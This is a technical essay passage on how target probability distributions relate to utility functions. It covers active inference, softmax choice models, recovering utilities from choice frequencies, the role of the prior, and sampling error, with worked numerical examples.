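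The subtraction leaves −α u(s), which can be negative and is no longer a code length. Sonata Green raised a similar objection, using the example of a wall that should have as many cubbyholes as possible. Each larger number of holes needs a shorter code, but only ten lengths are shorter than ten symbols. Allowing fractional lengths doesn't help, because infinitely many states would each need a higher probability than the first, and such probabilities cannot add to one. The algebraic equivalence extends to these cases, but no target distribution corresponds to the utility function.

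### Preference distributions in active inference

*Active inference*, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, uses a probability distribution in place of a utility function. This *preference distribution* gives higher probability to the states or observations an agent prefers, and the agent acts so that its observations will match its preferences. It compares plans by their *expected free energy*, which is lower for better plans. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, split expected free energy into several terms. The *risk* is the relative entropy between the distribution of states the agent expects under a plan and the distribution it prefers. *Ambiguity* measures how noisy the observations would be, and *novelty* terms reward plans that would teach the agent about its environment. A softmax over the negative expected free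 energies helps to set the probability of each plan.

The theory does not specify where the preference distribution should come from, and Torresan and colleagues note that researchers have largely neglected this question. They compared four agents in a simulated grid world. The agents differed in how strongly they were drawn to their goal (hard or soft goals) and in whether they had intermediate goals. Those with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how the environment worked. The destination was part of the task, so these differences came from how the designers spread preference over the other states.

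Researchers often construct the preference distribution by taking a softmax of rewards. Commenting on johnswentworth's post, mattmacdermott noted that the post uses the same construction, and that one term of Friston's expected free energy is exactly the cross-entropy. Friston's objective also contains an information-gain term, which the post's objective lacks.

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, call cross-entropy minimisation an *evidence objective* and relative-entropy minimisation a *divergence objective*. They gave a simulated agent a target with two humps, centred on 1 and 4, and let it adjust its own distribution. The agent's distribution collapsed to an extremely sharp spike at the target's highest point under the evidence objective, but reproduced both humps almost exactly under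 the divergence objective.

Millidge and colleagues suggest that the divergence objective can explain *probability matching*. When one option gives a reward 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, people often choose the worse option about 10 percent of the time, although always choosing the better one would earn more. Minimising relative entropy gives this pattern if the target over the two options is (0.9, 0.1), but the theory does not require that target. Under a softmax of the expected rewards with β = 1, people would choose the better option only 69 percent of the time, and reaching 90 percent requires a β of about 2.75.

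Hafner, Ortega, Friston and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, propose relative entropy as a single objective for perception and action. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments. Hafner et al. consider the joint distribution of an agent's inputs and its internal variables, such as its actions and its representations of the world. A target distribution over the same variables serves both as the agent's model of the world and as a statement of its preferences. Perception reduces the relative entropy between the actual distribution and the target by adjusting the representations to the inputs, and action reduces it by changing the inputs.

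They contrast this with active inference, which they say maximises the probability of inputs instead of matching the target distribution. Both kinds of agent explore while they have something left to learn. After learning everything, an active inference agent would settle on the single most probable input, whereas a divergence minimiser would keep sampling inputs in the target proportions.

### Full and partial observability

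Whether active inference matches its target depends on what the agent can observe. In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025) examined the claim by some proponents of active inference that expected utility theory is a special case of it. Kuhn starts with the penalised objective J and takes its softmax solution as the agent's preference distribution p. By the variational identity, J then equals a constant minus (1/β) KL(q||p).

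If the agent observes states directly, expected free energy is also KL(q||p), so the two agents choose the same actions. Kuhn assumes here that the preference distribution does not depend on the action. Without this assumption the argument fails, because a default that differed between actions would make Z differ too, so Z would no longer be a constant that can be ignored.

If the agent observes states only through noisy signals, the objectives differ. Kuhn shows that expected free energy then equals the divergence plus the average entropy of the observations given the state. (Hafner and colleagues arrange the terms differently and attribute the gap to the entropy of the inputs.) Suppose an agent prefers to observe A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and can choose between three plans:

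| Plan | Cross-entropy | Divergence | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of C every time | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| State varies in the target proportions, clear view | 1.030 | 0 | 0 |
| State never varies, noisy readings in the target proportions | 1.030 | 0 | 1.030 |

A divergence minimiser is indifferent between the last two plans, because both produce the preferred observations in the right proportions, but an active inference agent strongly prefers the varying state. Between the noisy sensor and a clear view of C, the active inference agent would choose the view of C, just as a plain maximiser would. Expected free energy therefore rewards variety only to the extent that observations carry information about the state, while the divergence objective also rewards variety that is pure noise. This complicates the argument by Millidge and colleagues that the divergence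 objective explains why agents seek information.

### Whether a target distribution says more than a utility function

Hafner and colleagues argue that distributions are a more general way to specify what an agent pursues than utility functions, since every system has a distribution but not every system has a utility function for which it is optimal. For example, a system that produces (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) maximises expected utility only if it is indifferent between the three states. But this comparison includes an entropy term for the distribution and omits it for the utility function. If the utility maximiser also receives an entropy bonus, setting u(s) = log p(s) makes any p optimal, so the two descriptions are equally general. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that the generality of distributions can be trivial, because one can always name a system's actual distribution as its target.

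Their treatment of ordinary reward maximisation confirms that the entropy term is the difference between the two. To write it as divergence minimisation, they use a target proportional to exp(r) times the distribution the agent itself produces, where r is the reward. The agent's distribution then cancels, leaving only expected reward. But this target shifts whenever the agent changes its behaviour, so it doesn't describe how the agent wants the world to be.

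johnswentworth favours probabilities because they give utilities a meaning. A saving of 5 bits is a definite amount of compression, whereas a utility gap of 5 is neither large nor small in itself. The commenter localdeity replied by imagining a world that takes 100 bits to describe, where somebody hates a randomly scattered quarter of the states and likes the rest. Guaranteeing a liked state saves less than half a bit, however terrible the hated states are. johnswentworth considered this a strength of the measure, because a target that covers three quarters of all states is easy to hit.

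localdeity then imagined ten heavy rocks and a wall of a hundred cubbyholes. Filling the top row narrows down the possibilities exactly as much as filling the bottom row, but takes far more work. johnswentworth answered that the work matters because the energy could have served some other purpose, and that a full description should include it. This answer is reasonable, but it means that the number of bits measures difficulty only after somebody has decided how much energy is worth. The number also depends on α. The gap between A and C is about 1.3 bits at α = 1 and 2.6 bits at α = 2, and a plain maximiser's choices give no reason to prefer either figure.

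Kuhn defends expected utility against the charge that it neglects information and risk. One standard example is a T-shaped maze with a reward of 1 in one arm, a penalty of 1 in the other, and a cue elsewhere that reveals which arm has the reward. The agent has two moves and cannot leave an arm after entering it. Kuhn points out that an expected-utility agent will look at the cue first, because doing so is worth 1, while guessing is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. Earlier work held that such an agent would be indifferent to the cue.

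In another version, the agent can leave an arm. Kuhn treats guessing as an even chance of a reward of 2 or 0, and looking first as a certain reward of 1. An agent whose utility equals its reward is indifferent between the two. If utility is instead the square root of reward, guessing has an expected utility of about 0.71 and looking first has a utility of 1, so a risk-averse agent looks first.

In Kuhn's example, a paraglider can attempt a mountain 1 kilometre high with a 60 percent chance of success, or one 1.5 kilometres high with a 40 percent chance. Failure is worth 0. An active inference agent whose preference distribution is a softmax of height is indifferent, because the two attempts have the same expected height (0.6) and the same entropy (0.673). A chooser whose utility is the square root of height prefers the lower mountain, by 0.6 to 0.49. An active inference agent would also prefer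 it if its preference distribution were a softmax of the square root of height. The example is therefore an objection to building preferences directly from rewards, not to expressing them as probabilities. Kuhn doubts that active inference can accept different utilities for different agents, because the theory is grounded in physics.

For finitely many states, a target distribution with no zeros has one more free parameter than a utility function in the classical sense. With three states, the target has two free probabilities, while the utility function has only one free value, u(B), once we fix its zero and unit by setting u(A) = 0 and u(C) = 1. In the running example, u(B) is about 0.44. The target's extra parameter is the scale of utility relative to entropy, which determines how often the chooser should pick a state worse than C.

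## From a target distribution back to a utility function

Once the chooser pays a penalty for departing from its default, it can reproduce any target that gives every state a positive probability (provided the default does so too). To find the utilities that lead to it, we put the target p on the left of the softmax formula, divide by the prior, take logarithms and solve for utility, as in the proof of the variational identity. This gives

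u(s) = (1/β) log(p(s)/p0(s)) + (1/β) log Z.

We cannot calculate Z without already knowing the utilities, but Z is the same for every state, so the last term is only a constant. Any other constant c works equally well:

u(s) = (1/β) log(p(s)/p0(s)) + c.

To check this, we multiply the right-hand side by β, exponentiate, and multiply by the prior, which gives p(s) exp(βc). Because the target probabilities sum to one, these products sum to exp(βc), and dividing by that sum gives p(s) for any c. Given the prior and β, every such target therefore has a utility function that is unique up to the constant c.

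For the target (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and a uniform prior, the ratios p(s)/p0(s) are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5, and their logarithms are −0.511, −0.105 and 0.405. The utility of B therefore exceeds that of A by 0.405/β, and the utility of C exceeds that of A by 0.916/β. A uniform prior cancels out of every comparison, so these gaps equal ln(0.3/0.2)/β and ln(0.5/0.2)/β. Any other prior would change at least one of them.

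We can check the answer by computing the distribution it produces when β = 2 and u(A) = 0. The utilities of B and C are 0.203 and 0.458. Multiplying all three utilities by β gives 0, 0.405 and 0.916. These are the utilities that led to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) at β = 1 in the forward example, so the recovered utilities produce the same distribution at β = 2.

### The constant, the scale and the sign

Adding a constant c to every utility leaves behaviour unchanged, so c cannot be inferred from choices among these states. One convention is to choose c so that the worst state has utility 0. Another is to set c = 0, which makes the value of the whole choice problem zero.

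The constant matters when someone compares utilities across separate problems. Suppose an observer recovers one set of utilities from a person's commuting choices and another from their lunch choices. Adding 10 to every lunch utility would fit the records just as well, so the observer cannot tell whether the worst lunch is better than the best commute. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a general formula for all the rewards compatible with a given way of acting. For a chooser who ignores the future, the formula leaves one free constant for each situation.

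The scale is undetermined too, because β and u enter the softmax formula only as the product βu. Doubling every utility and halving β gives the same distribution. A second chooser with the same uniform prior and frequencies of 0.105, 0.237 and 0.658 has log ratios twice those of the first. It may care twice as much about the differences between the states, or its penalty for departing from its default may be half as large, and the frequencies fit both explanations. Ortega and Braun (2012) give a rule for converting between such explanations. If β changes from β₁ to β₂ while the target and the prior stay fixed, each utility must change by −(1/β₁ − 1/β₂) log(p(s)/p0(s)). Going from β = 1 to β = 2 halves every difference in utility.

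One pair of states with a known utility difference is enough to fix the scale. Suppose C is worth £2 more than A to the chooser. Then 0.916/β = £2, so β is 0.458 per pound and B is worth about 89 pence more than A. An observer who doesn't know any such difference can create one by making A £1 cheaper and measuring the change in the odds of A against C. If the odds rise from 0.4 to 0.632, they have grown by a factor of exp(0.458), which again gives β = 0.458 per pound. This method assumes that the default does not respond to the price and that utility is proportional to money for small sums.

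Money also provides a unit when the options are gambles. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) notes that differences in expected utility have an arbitrary scale, whereas the certainty equivalent of a gamble over money is itself a sum of money.

Even the direction of preference depends on the assumption that β is positive. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) also allows a negative β, which describes an adversary who gives more probability to worse states. Reversing the signs of β and every utility leaves their product unchanged, so the target (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) could come from an adversary for whom A is the best state.

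### From frequencies to gambles

In classical utility theory, the gaps between utilities describe a person's attitude to gambles. B's utility lies about 44 percent of the way from A's to C's, whatever β and the constant are. If the recovered numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the chooser should be indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 44 percent chance of C and a 56 percent chance of A.

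Choices among riskless states cannot show that the recovered utilities are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, because choice frequencies may reflect something other than attitudes to gambles. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) interprets utilities derived from choice frequencies as "psychometric", meaning that a larger gap indicates a more intense preference and an easier comparison. Almost everybody offered either £10 or £11 takes £11, so the log ratio of the choice frequencies is enormous. The same people may divide evenly between two holidays that each cost thousands. If we read the log ratios as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, a single pound would matter far more than the choice of holiday, and people would take absurd risks to get it.

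Dagsvik (2006), in *Axiomatization of Stochastic Models for Choice under Uncertainty*, identifies the extra assumption needed. The chooser in Dagsvik's theory faces the same menu of gambles many times and does not always pick the same one. Dagsvik assumes Luce's axiom, under which the odds between two gambles don't depend on what else is on the menu, along with a mild continuity condition and a version of the classical independence axiom. The independence axiom concerns mixing. If the chooser picks one gamble over another at least half the time, it must still do so after an experimenter mixes both with the same third gamble in the same proportion. Under these axioms, the probability of choosing a gamble is proportional to

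exp(h(V)),

where V is its expected utility and h is an increasing function that the axioms leave open. The log ratios between certain states then give the gaps in h(u), which need not match the gaps in u.

To make h linear, Dagsvik strengthens the independence axiom. Suppose the chooser picks gamble 1 over gamble 2 at least as often as it picks gamble 3 over gamble 4. "Strong independence" requires that mixing all four with a fifth gamble in the same proportion preserve this ordering. Log ratios are then von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor.

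A different h changes the predictions. In the strict expected utility model, which Luce and Patrick Suppes proposed in 1965, the probability of choosing a gamble is proportional to its expected utility, so h is the logarithm. *Choice among Lotteries when Preferences are Stochastic* (Dagsvik, 1998) derives a family of models that includes this one. Under the strict model, frequencies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 imply utilities in the ratio 2 to 3 to 5, which puts B only a third of the way from A to C. If the chooser can take either B for certain or a gamble with a 40 percent chance of C and otherwise A, it takes the gamble 49.0 percent of the time with a linear h and 51.6 percent under the strict model. An experimenter would need about 1,500 such choices to separate the two predictions by two standard errors.

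Noise also complicates the usual test of independence. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) describes the test, in which a person chooses one option from each of two pairs. The first pair offers a certain prize or a chance of a better one. The second offers the same prizes, with both probabilities multiplied by the same fraction. Choosing the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second violates expected utility theory. This pattern is called the *common ratio effect*.

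A softmax chooser with a linear h will often show the same pattern. Suppose it takes the certain prize 80 percent of the time. Dividing both chances of winning by four divides the gap in expected utility by four, so it takes the safer option only 59 percent of the time. If the two choices are independent, it shows the common ratio pattern in 33 percent of trials and the opposite reversal in only 12 percent, even though its utilities are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Dagsvik also notes that the stochastic theory allows for the common ratio effect. A chooser that takes the safer option more than half the time in the original pair but less than half the time in the scaled-down pair would be stronger evidence against the theory, because scaling down the chances shrinks the utility gap but cannot change its sign.

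Researchers can also measure the utility of lotteries directly. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) fitted utilities to language models' choices between pairs of outcomes described in text, using a model with Gaussian noise instead of the softmax. It compared the utility of each lottery with the average utility of its outcomes and found that the two agreed more closely in larger models.

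### Ortega and Braun's theorem

The log-ratio formula depends on a model of how the chooser trades utility against a penalty. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, arrive at a logarithm without assuming that trade-off. They define utility for events, which are sets of states, and write U(A|B) for the utility of event A once event B holds. Their three conditions match their later axioms for the cost of effort, with two changes. More probable events now have higher utility, and utilities add over joint events only up to a constant k:

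U(A and B|C) = U(A|C) + U(B|A and C) − k.

Like cost, utility depends only on the conditional probability, so U(A|B) = f(P(A|B)), with the same function f for every distribution.

The theorem is that f(P) = α log P + k, where α is a positive number that plays the role of 1/β.

For the proof, take n events, each with probability p given the ones before it. Together they have probability pⁿ. Let g = f − k. Additivity requires g(pⁿ) = n g(p). It also requires g(1) = 0, so g is negative for every probability below 1.

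The tenth power of 0.3 lies between the 17th and 18th powers of 0.5. Because g increases with probability, 10 g(0.3) must lie between 17 g(0.5) and 18 g(0.5), so the ratio g(0.3)/g(0.5) lies between 1.7 and 1.8. Using the thousandth power of 0.3 narrows this to between 1.736 and 1.737. As the power grows, both bounds converge to log 0.3 / log 0.5, so the ratio must equal that value. The same argument works for any pair of probabilities, so g must be a multiple of the logarithm.

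The proof needs a single f that applies to every distribution. With only the three states A, B and C, there are too few events to build long chains, and functions other than the logarithm also satisfy the conditions. The 2011 version of the theory makes the need for a single f clearer. There, Ortega and Braun define the utility gain from A, once B holds, as U(A and B) − U(B). These gains add up by definition, so the substantive assumption is that the gain depends only on the conditional probability.

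Additivity allows diminishing returns. In an example from Ortega and Braun's *A conversion between utility and information* (2009), the utility of coffee and a croissant is the utility of the coffee plus that of the croissant given the coffee, apart from the constant. They add that two coffees need not be worth twice as much as one, because the value of the second depends on having had the first.

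More strangely, adding a detail to an event can never raise its utility. Suppose someone drinks coffee on 80 percent of mornings and has a croissant with it on 90 percent of those. With α = 1 and k = 0, the utility of coffee is ln 0.8, or −0.223, and the utility of coffee with a croissant is ln 0.72, or −0.329. The more specific event ranks lower even though this person nearly always wants the croissant. Coffee *without* a croissant has utility ln 0.08, or −2.526, so these utilities make sense as preferences only if we compare equally specific events.

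The same thing happens in the running example, where "A or B" has probability 0.5 and therefore the same utility as C, although A and B are each worse than C. A gamble between A and B could not be as good as C, so the utility of an event makes more sense as the value of a menu. If we take the entropy bonus as the penalty term and drop the constant (1/β) log n, the value of being free to choose between A and B is (1/β) log(exp(β u(A)) + exp(β u(B))), which is the utility that the theorem assigns to "A or B". Adding an option never lowers a menu's value, so a broader event never has lower utility.

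The utility must be logarithmic also because of the additivity assumption. If utilities multiplied over joint events, powers of probability would satisfy the condition instead. Using probability itself as the utility would put B a third of the way from A to C, as in the strict expected utility model. The theorem therefore does not determine how the chooser will treat gambles.

The premise that more probable events are more desirable is harder to accept. Ortega and Braun call it a teleological interpretation of probability, and in the 2009 paper they apply it to environments as well as agents. One of their examples is a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. By their formula, heads is better than tails for the coin by ln 9, or about 2.2. The 2010 paper distinguishes the probabilities with which a system produces its own outputs from those it assigns to its inputs. The premise is plausible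 at most for outputs, since a sailor who expects a storm with probability 0.9 does not want one.

The assumption that whatever is probable is desired can fail for outputs too, since a commuter who takes the bus because it stops outside her door may not prefer buses. Ortega and Braun handle this by adding a new target utility to the utilities already implied by the initial distribution p0, which leads back to the softmax formula. The logarithm of the final probability p(s) then combines the commuter's habits with her tastes, while log(p(s)/p0(s)) isolates her tastes. If p0 is uniform, the two measures differ only by a constant. By 2012, Ortega and Braun were applying the three conditions to the costs of changing behaviour instead of to utilities, so they no longer needed the assumption.

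*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) distinguishes models in which a chooser trades utility against uncertainty from models in which it keeps its beliefs and behaviour close to a reference distribution. In a trade-off model with a non-uniform default, a high-utility state can be rare because the default gives it low probability. This cannot happen if we define utility as the logarithm of the state's probability.

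### Sampling error

A designer who specifies a target knows its probabilities exactly, but an observer has to estimate them from counts. Suppose that we see n independent choices and estimate each probability by the share of choices that ended in that state. When the counts are large, the variance of the logarithm of the estimate for state i is about (1 − p_i)/(n p_i). Because the states compete for the same n observations, an unusually high count for one tends to go with a low count for another. This adds 2/n to the variance of the log ratio between states i and j, and the total simplifies to

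variance ≈ 1/(n p_i) + 1/(n p_j).

Medical statisticians use a similar formula to compare risks in two groups of patients. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* gives a version that subtracts the reciprocal of each group's size, because the groups are separate samples and a higher count in one doesn't lower the count in the other.

With 1,000 observations, the variance for A against C is 1/200 + 1/500 = 0.007, so the standard error is about 0.084. A 95 percent confidence interval for the gap of 0.916 runs from about 0.75 to 1.08 (all divided by β). With 100 observations, it would run from about 0.40 to 1.44. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 70,000 observations. The position of B between A and C, which doesn't depend on β, is 0.44 with a standard error of about 0.08 for 1,000 observations.

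These figures assume independent choices, but habits can make a person's choices correlated. *Inference for binomial probability based on dependent Bernoulli random variables* studies correlated observations. If every pair of observations has correlation ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With 1,000 observations, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard error for A against C from 0.084 to about 0.28.

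Rare states are the hardest to measure, because the smaller count dominates the variance. One extra observation changes the log frequency of a state seen 500 times by 0.002, and that of a state seen once by 0.69. The table compares states of different probabilities with a state of probability 0.5.

| Probability of the state | Expected count in 1,000 | Standard error of the log ratio | Observations for a standard error of 0.1 | Chance of no sighting in 1,000 |
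|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 0.08 | 700 | practically zero |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.32 | 10,200 | 0.00004 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.0 (rough) | 100,200 | 0.37 |

Under a uniform prior, the rarest states have the lowest utility, so an observer learns least about the outcomes the chooser most wants to avoid.

A very noisy chooser visits every state often, but its choices give imprecise estimates of utility because its log ratios are close to zero and dividing by a small β magnifies their errors. With two states, a uniform prior and a known β, the relative error of the utility gap is smallest when the chooser picks the better state about 92 percent of the time. A thousand choices then give a standard error of about 5 percent of the gap, compared with 7 percent if the chooser picks the better state 99 percent of the time and 16 percent if it does so 60 percent of the time.

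If a state never appears in the sample, its estimated probability is zero and its estimated utility is minus infinity. *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test* describes the common remedy, which is to add 0.5 to every count. When the observations are independent, this also removes the main part of a bias that makes estimated log-odds slightly too low for rare states. For a state with probability 0.01 and 1,000 observations, the uncorrected bias is about 0.05, much less than the standard error of 0.32.

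For an unseen state, however, the corrected figure depends mostly on the sample size. If C appears 500 times in 1,000 observations, the unseen state's estimated utility is ln(500.5/0.5)/β, or about 6.9/β, below C's. If C appears 5,000 times in 10,000 observations and the other state remains unseen, the gap grows to about 9.2/β. Adding 1 to each count instead of 0.5 would reduce the first gap from 6.9/β to 6.2/β.

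A bound is more informative than such an estimate. A state with a probability above 0.003 has less than a 5 percent chance of being absent from 1,000 independent observations. With a uniform prior, an observer can therefore be fairly confident that the unseen state's utility is at least ln(0.5/0.003)/β, or about 5.1/β, below C's. The sample puts no limit on how much lower it could be. If the state's true probability is zero, further observations will never provide that limit, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour does not determine rewards on events of probability zero.

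## What must be assumed about the prior over states

More observations reduce sampling error but cannot correct a wrong prior. The formula u(s) = (1/β) log(p(s)/p0(s)) + c requires both the target distribution p and the prior p0, and a record of choices gives only p. An analyst can make the same record fit any utility function by choosing a suitable p0.

### Any utility function fits some prior

Take a finite set of states, a target p that gives each of them a positive probability, a positive β and any finite utility function u. Define the prior

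p0(s) = p(s) exp(−β u(s)) / K, where K = Σ p(s) exp(−β u(s)).

The values p0(s) are all positive and add to one, so p0 is a valid prior. A softmax chooser multiplies p0(s) by exp(β u(s)), which cancels the exponential in p0(s) and leaves p(s)/K. Rescaling these values to add to one gives p(s). The proof works for any u.

Suppose the target over states A, B and C is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and β = 1. If the chooser values A at 5 units more than B or C, the prior (0.002, 0.374, 0.624), rounded to three decimals, produces this target. If the chooser is indifferent between all three states, the prior (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) produces it too. Both explanations fit because the target provides only two independent numbers, while the prior and the utility gaps contain four unknowns.

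The trouble arises because the softmax formula contains the prior and the utility only through the product p0(s) exp(β u(s)). Ortega and Braun (2010) observe that changing the initial distribution is equivalent to changing the corresponding utility. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) rewrites the prior as a bonus of (1/β) log p0 added to the utility of each action. A prior that favours one option over another by 7 to 1 therefore has the same effect on choices as a utility advantage of (ln 7)/β.

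A different prior can reverse the ranking of the states:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target p | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| p/p0 with a uniform prior | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| p/p0 with the prior (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.71 |

The uniform prior ranks C first and A last, while the prior (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) ranks A first and C last. Suppose an animal spends these shares of its time in a marsh (A), a wood (B) and a meadow (C). If the three habitats were equally easy to end up in, we would conclude that it likes the meadow best. But if the meadow covers 70 percent of its range and the marsh 10 percent, an animal wandering at random would spend more time in the meadow and less in the marsh than this one does, so we would conclude that it likes the marsh best.

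Both explanations fit the present behaviour exactly, but they predict different results when β doubles. With the uniform prior, the share of C rises from 0.5 to 0.658. With the prior (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the new distribution is about (0.331, 0.373, 0.296), so the share of C falls.

An approximately correct prior may be good enough for some purposes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before those models lead to wrong conclusions about reward. If an analyst misjudges the default odds between two states by some factor, the recovered utility gap is wrong by the logarithm of that factor, divided by β. An analyst who assumes a uniform prior will correctly rank C above A as long as the true default odds of C to A are less than 2.5 to 1, the ratio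 of their observed frequencies, but will get the size of the gap wrong unless the default odds are exactly even.

### Rewarding the logarithm of the target

A designer who ignores the prior makes a related mistake. Suppose the designer wants the distribution p = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and sets u(s) = log p(s) with β = 1. This produces p if the system's prior is uniform. If the prior is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the system multiplies each prior probability by the target probability, which gives 0.02, 0.06 and 0.35. Dividing by their sum, 0.43, gives about (0.05, 0.14, 0.81).

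The system was already producing too much C, and the reward makes it produce even more. Its relative entropy to the target, KL(q||p), rises from 0.085 to 0.222, so the designer would have done better to leave the system unchanged. The correct utility is log(p(s)/p0(s)), or about 0.693 for A, 0.405 for B and −0.336 for C. C has the lowest utility, even though the designer wants it most often, because the system produces too much of it by default.

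A designer who uses the wrong prior can detect the mistake by running the system and counting how often each state occurs. An observer can't detect this mistake from the observed frequencies, because the recovered utility and the wrong prior together reproduce them exactly.

### Assuming a uniform prior

Analysts who know nothing about the prior often assume it is uniform, but whether it is uniform depends on how they divide the world into states. Suppose A is the train, B is the car and C is the bus, and the commuter can choose between five bus routes. If we count each route as a state, there are seven states, and a uniform prior gives the bus a total probability of 5/7. The ratios p/p0 become 1.4 for the train, 2.1 for the car and 0.7 for the bus. The car now ranks first and the bus last, although the commuter's behaviour hasn't changed. Two bus routes would be enough to put the car first.

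The ranking changes because the uniform rule assigns more probability to C when C is listed in more detail, not because of a fault in the recovery formula. If we instead split C into finer states and divide its existing prior probability among them, the odds between A, B and C as a whole stay the same. The ratio p(C)/p0(C) then gives the value of having C available as a menu of those finer states.

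Evans and Prokopenko recount a well-known version of this problem. A traveller is indifferent between a car and a blue bus and takes each half of the time. Then a red bus becomes available, identical to the blue one except for its colour. A softmax with a uniform prior predicts that the traveller will now take each vehicle a third of the time, but a traveller who doesn't care about colour would presumably still drive half of the time. A prior of 1/2 on the car and 1/4 on each bus gives the plausible answer. But to choose this prior, the analyst must already know that the two buses are variants of one option, and must change the prior when the second bus arrives.

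The best-known argument for uniform priors comes from Jaynes (1968), *Prior Probabilities*, which starts from the requirement that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Jaynes proposes the distribution with the highest entropy among those that agree with the information, because it assumes the least about everything else. With a finite list of states and no other information, this distribution is uniform. Further information can make it non-uniform. In Jaynes's example, an impurity atom can sit at any of many sites in a crystal, and X-ray experiments have shown that the average of cos(kx) over the occupied positions x is 0.3. The distribution with the highest entropy is then a softmax, proportional to exp(0.63 cos(kx)).

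Jaynes's priors describe what somebody knows, whereas p0 describes what a chooser does by default. An observer's ignorance of a commuter's habits is not evidence that she has none. Jaynes says that a maximum-entropy distribution is by far the most likely to appear in an experiment if the calculation includes every constraint at work. He regards failed predictions as informative. For example, Gibbs's methods gave the wrong heat capacities for real materials because they lacked the constraint that energy comes in discrete levels, and this discovery led to quantum theory. For a chooser, though, a wrong prior produces no such discrepancy in a single record, because the fitted utilities compensate for the error.

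### Continuous and infinite sets of states

If the states form a continuum, it isn't clear what "uniform" means. Suppose a listener sets the volume of a radio many times. We can record each setting as the power of the sound, y, or as its logarithm, x, which is the basis of the decibel scale. Suppose x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If we take the density of x as the target, assume a uniform prior over x and set β = 1, the recovered utility is −x²/2 plus a constant, so the listener's favourite setting is x = 0.

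Now we describe the same settings by power, y = exp(x). A small interval of width dx corresponds to an interval of width y dx, so the density of y is the density of x divided by y. Its logarithm is

−x²/2 − x + constant = −(x + 1)²/2 + another constant.

The peak has moved to x = −1, where the power is about 0.37 instead of 1. The listener's favourite volume differs by about 4.3 decibels depending on the units the analyst used to record the settings.

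The difficulty disappears if we also specify a default density. Changing from x to y divides both densities by y, so their ratio stays the same. A *reference measure* assigns a default weight to each range of states. An analyst who takes the logarithm of the target density alone is implicitly using one that gives equal weight to equal intervals of whatever variable is in use.

Jaynes recognised that maximum entropy has the same weakness for continuous quantities. His solution is to find the changes that turn the problem into an equivalent one and require that they leave the reference measure the same. For example, if the unit of power should not matter, the range from 1 to 2 must have the same weight as the range from 10 to 20. Only a density proportional to 1/y meets this requirement for every change of unit, and it is uniform in x. By this argument, the favourite setting is x = 0. But the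 argument applies to someone who knows nothing about the scale of the quantity. If the radio always starts at a low volume, the listener's default is probably close to that volume.

Jaynes's measure also has infinite total weight over the positive values of y, so, like equal weights on all the whole numbers, it cannot be scaled into a probability distribution. The forward problem may still have a solution. Perlaza and colleagues point out that relative entropy then loses some of its usual properties. The relative entropy of a normal distribution with respect to ordinary length on the real line is negative if the variance is above about 0.059, and zero at that variance even though the two measures are different. The chooser may also have no default to return to as β approaches 0, because it can keep reducing the penalty by spreading its distribution further.

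The inverse formula still works, since the missing normalising factor only changes the constant c. With equal weights on the whole numbers, the target p(n) = (1/2)^n gives a utility that falls by 0.693/β with each step. Any other target would also give a utility with no lower bound under these weights, because probabilities that add to one must become arbitrarily small. The lack of a lower bound is therefore not evidence about the chooser's preferences. With the prior (1/2)^n, the target (1/2)^n would give the same utility to every state.

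### States with probability zero

So far every state has had a positive probability under both the target and the prior. If a probability is zero, the result depends on which one it is:

| | Prior p0(s) is positive | Prior p0(s) is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Target p(s) is positive | The formula gives a finite utility | No utility function works |
| Target p(s) is zero | Utility would have to be minus infinity | Any utility works |

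If the target gives positive probability to a state that has zero probability under the prior, KL(p||p0) is infinite and raising that state's reward has no effect. The designer has to change the prior, for instance by showing the system how to reach the state.

When the target excludes a state that the prior includes, no finite utility reproduces the target exactly, but giving that state a low utility comes close. For example, if the prior over states A, B and C is uniform and the target is (0, 0.4, 0.6), setting A's utility 13.3/β below C's reduces the probability of A to about one in a million.

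If a state never occurs, an observer may not know whether its prior is zero. A commuter who never travels by helicopter may dislike helicopters or may have no access to one. If she has no access, her behaviour gives no evidence of how much she would enjoy the flight. The prior also limits what an observer can learn from a softmax chooser with a very large β. Perlaza and colleagues prove that such a chooser settles on the best states only if its prior gives some probability to states arbitrarily close to the best. Otherwise it settles on the best states its prior allows, which an observer could mistake for the best overall.

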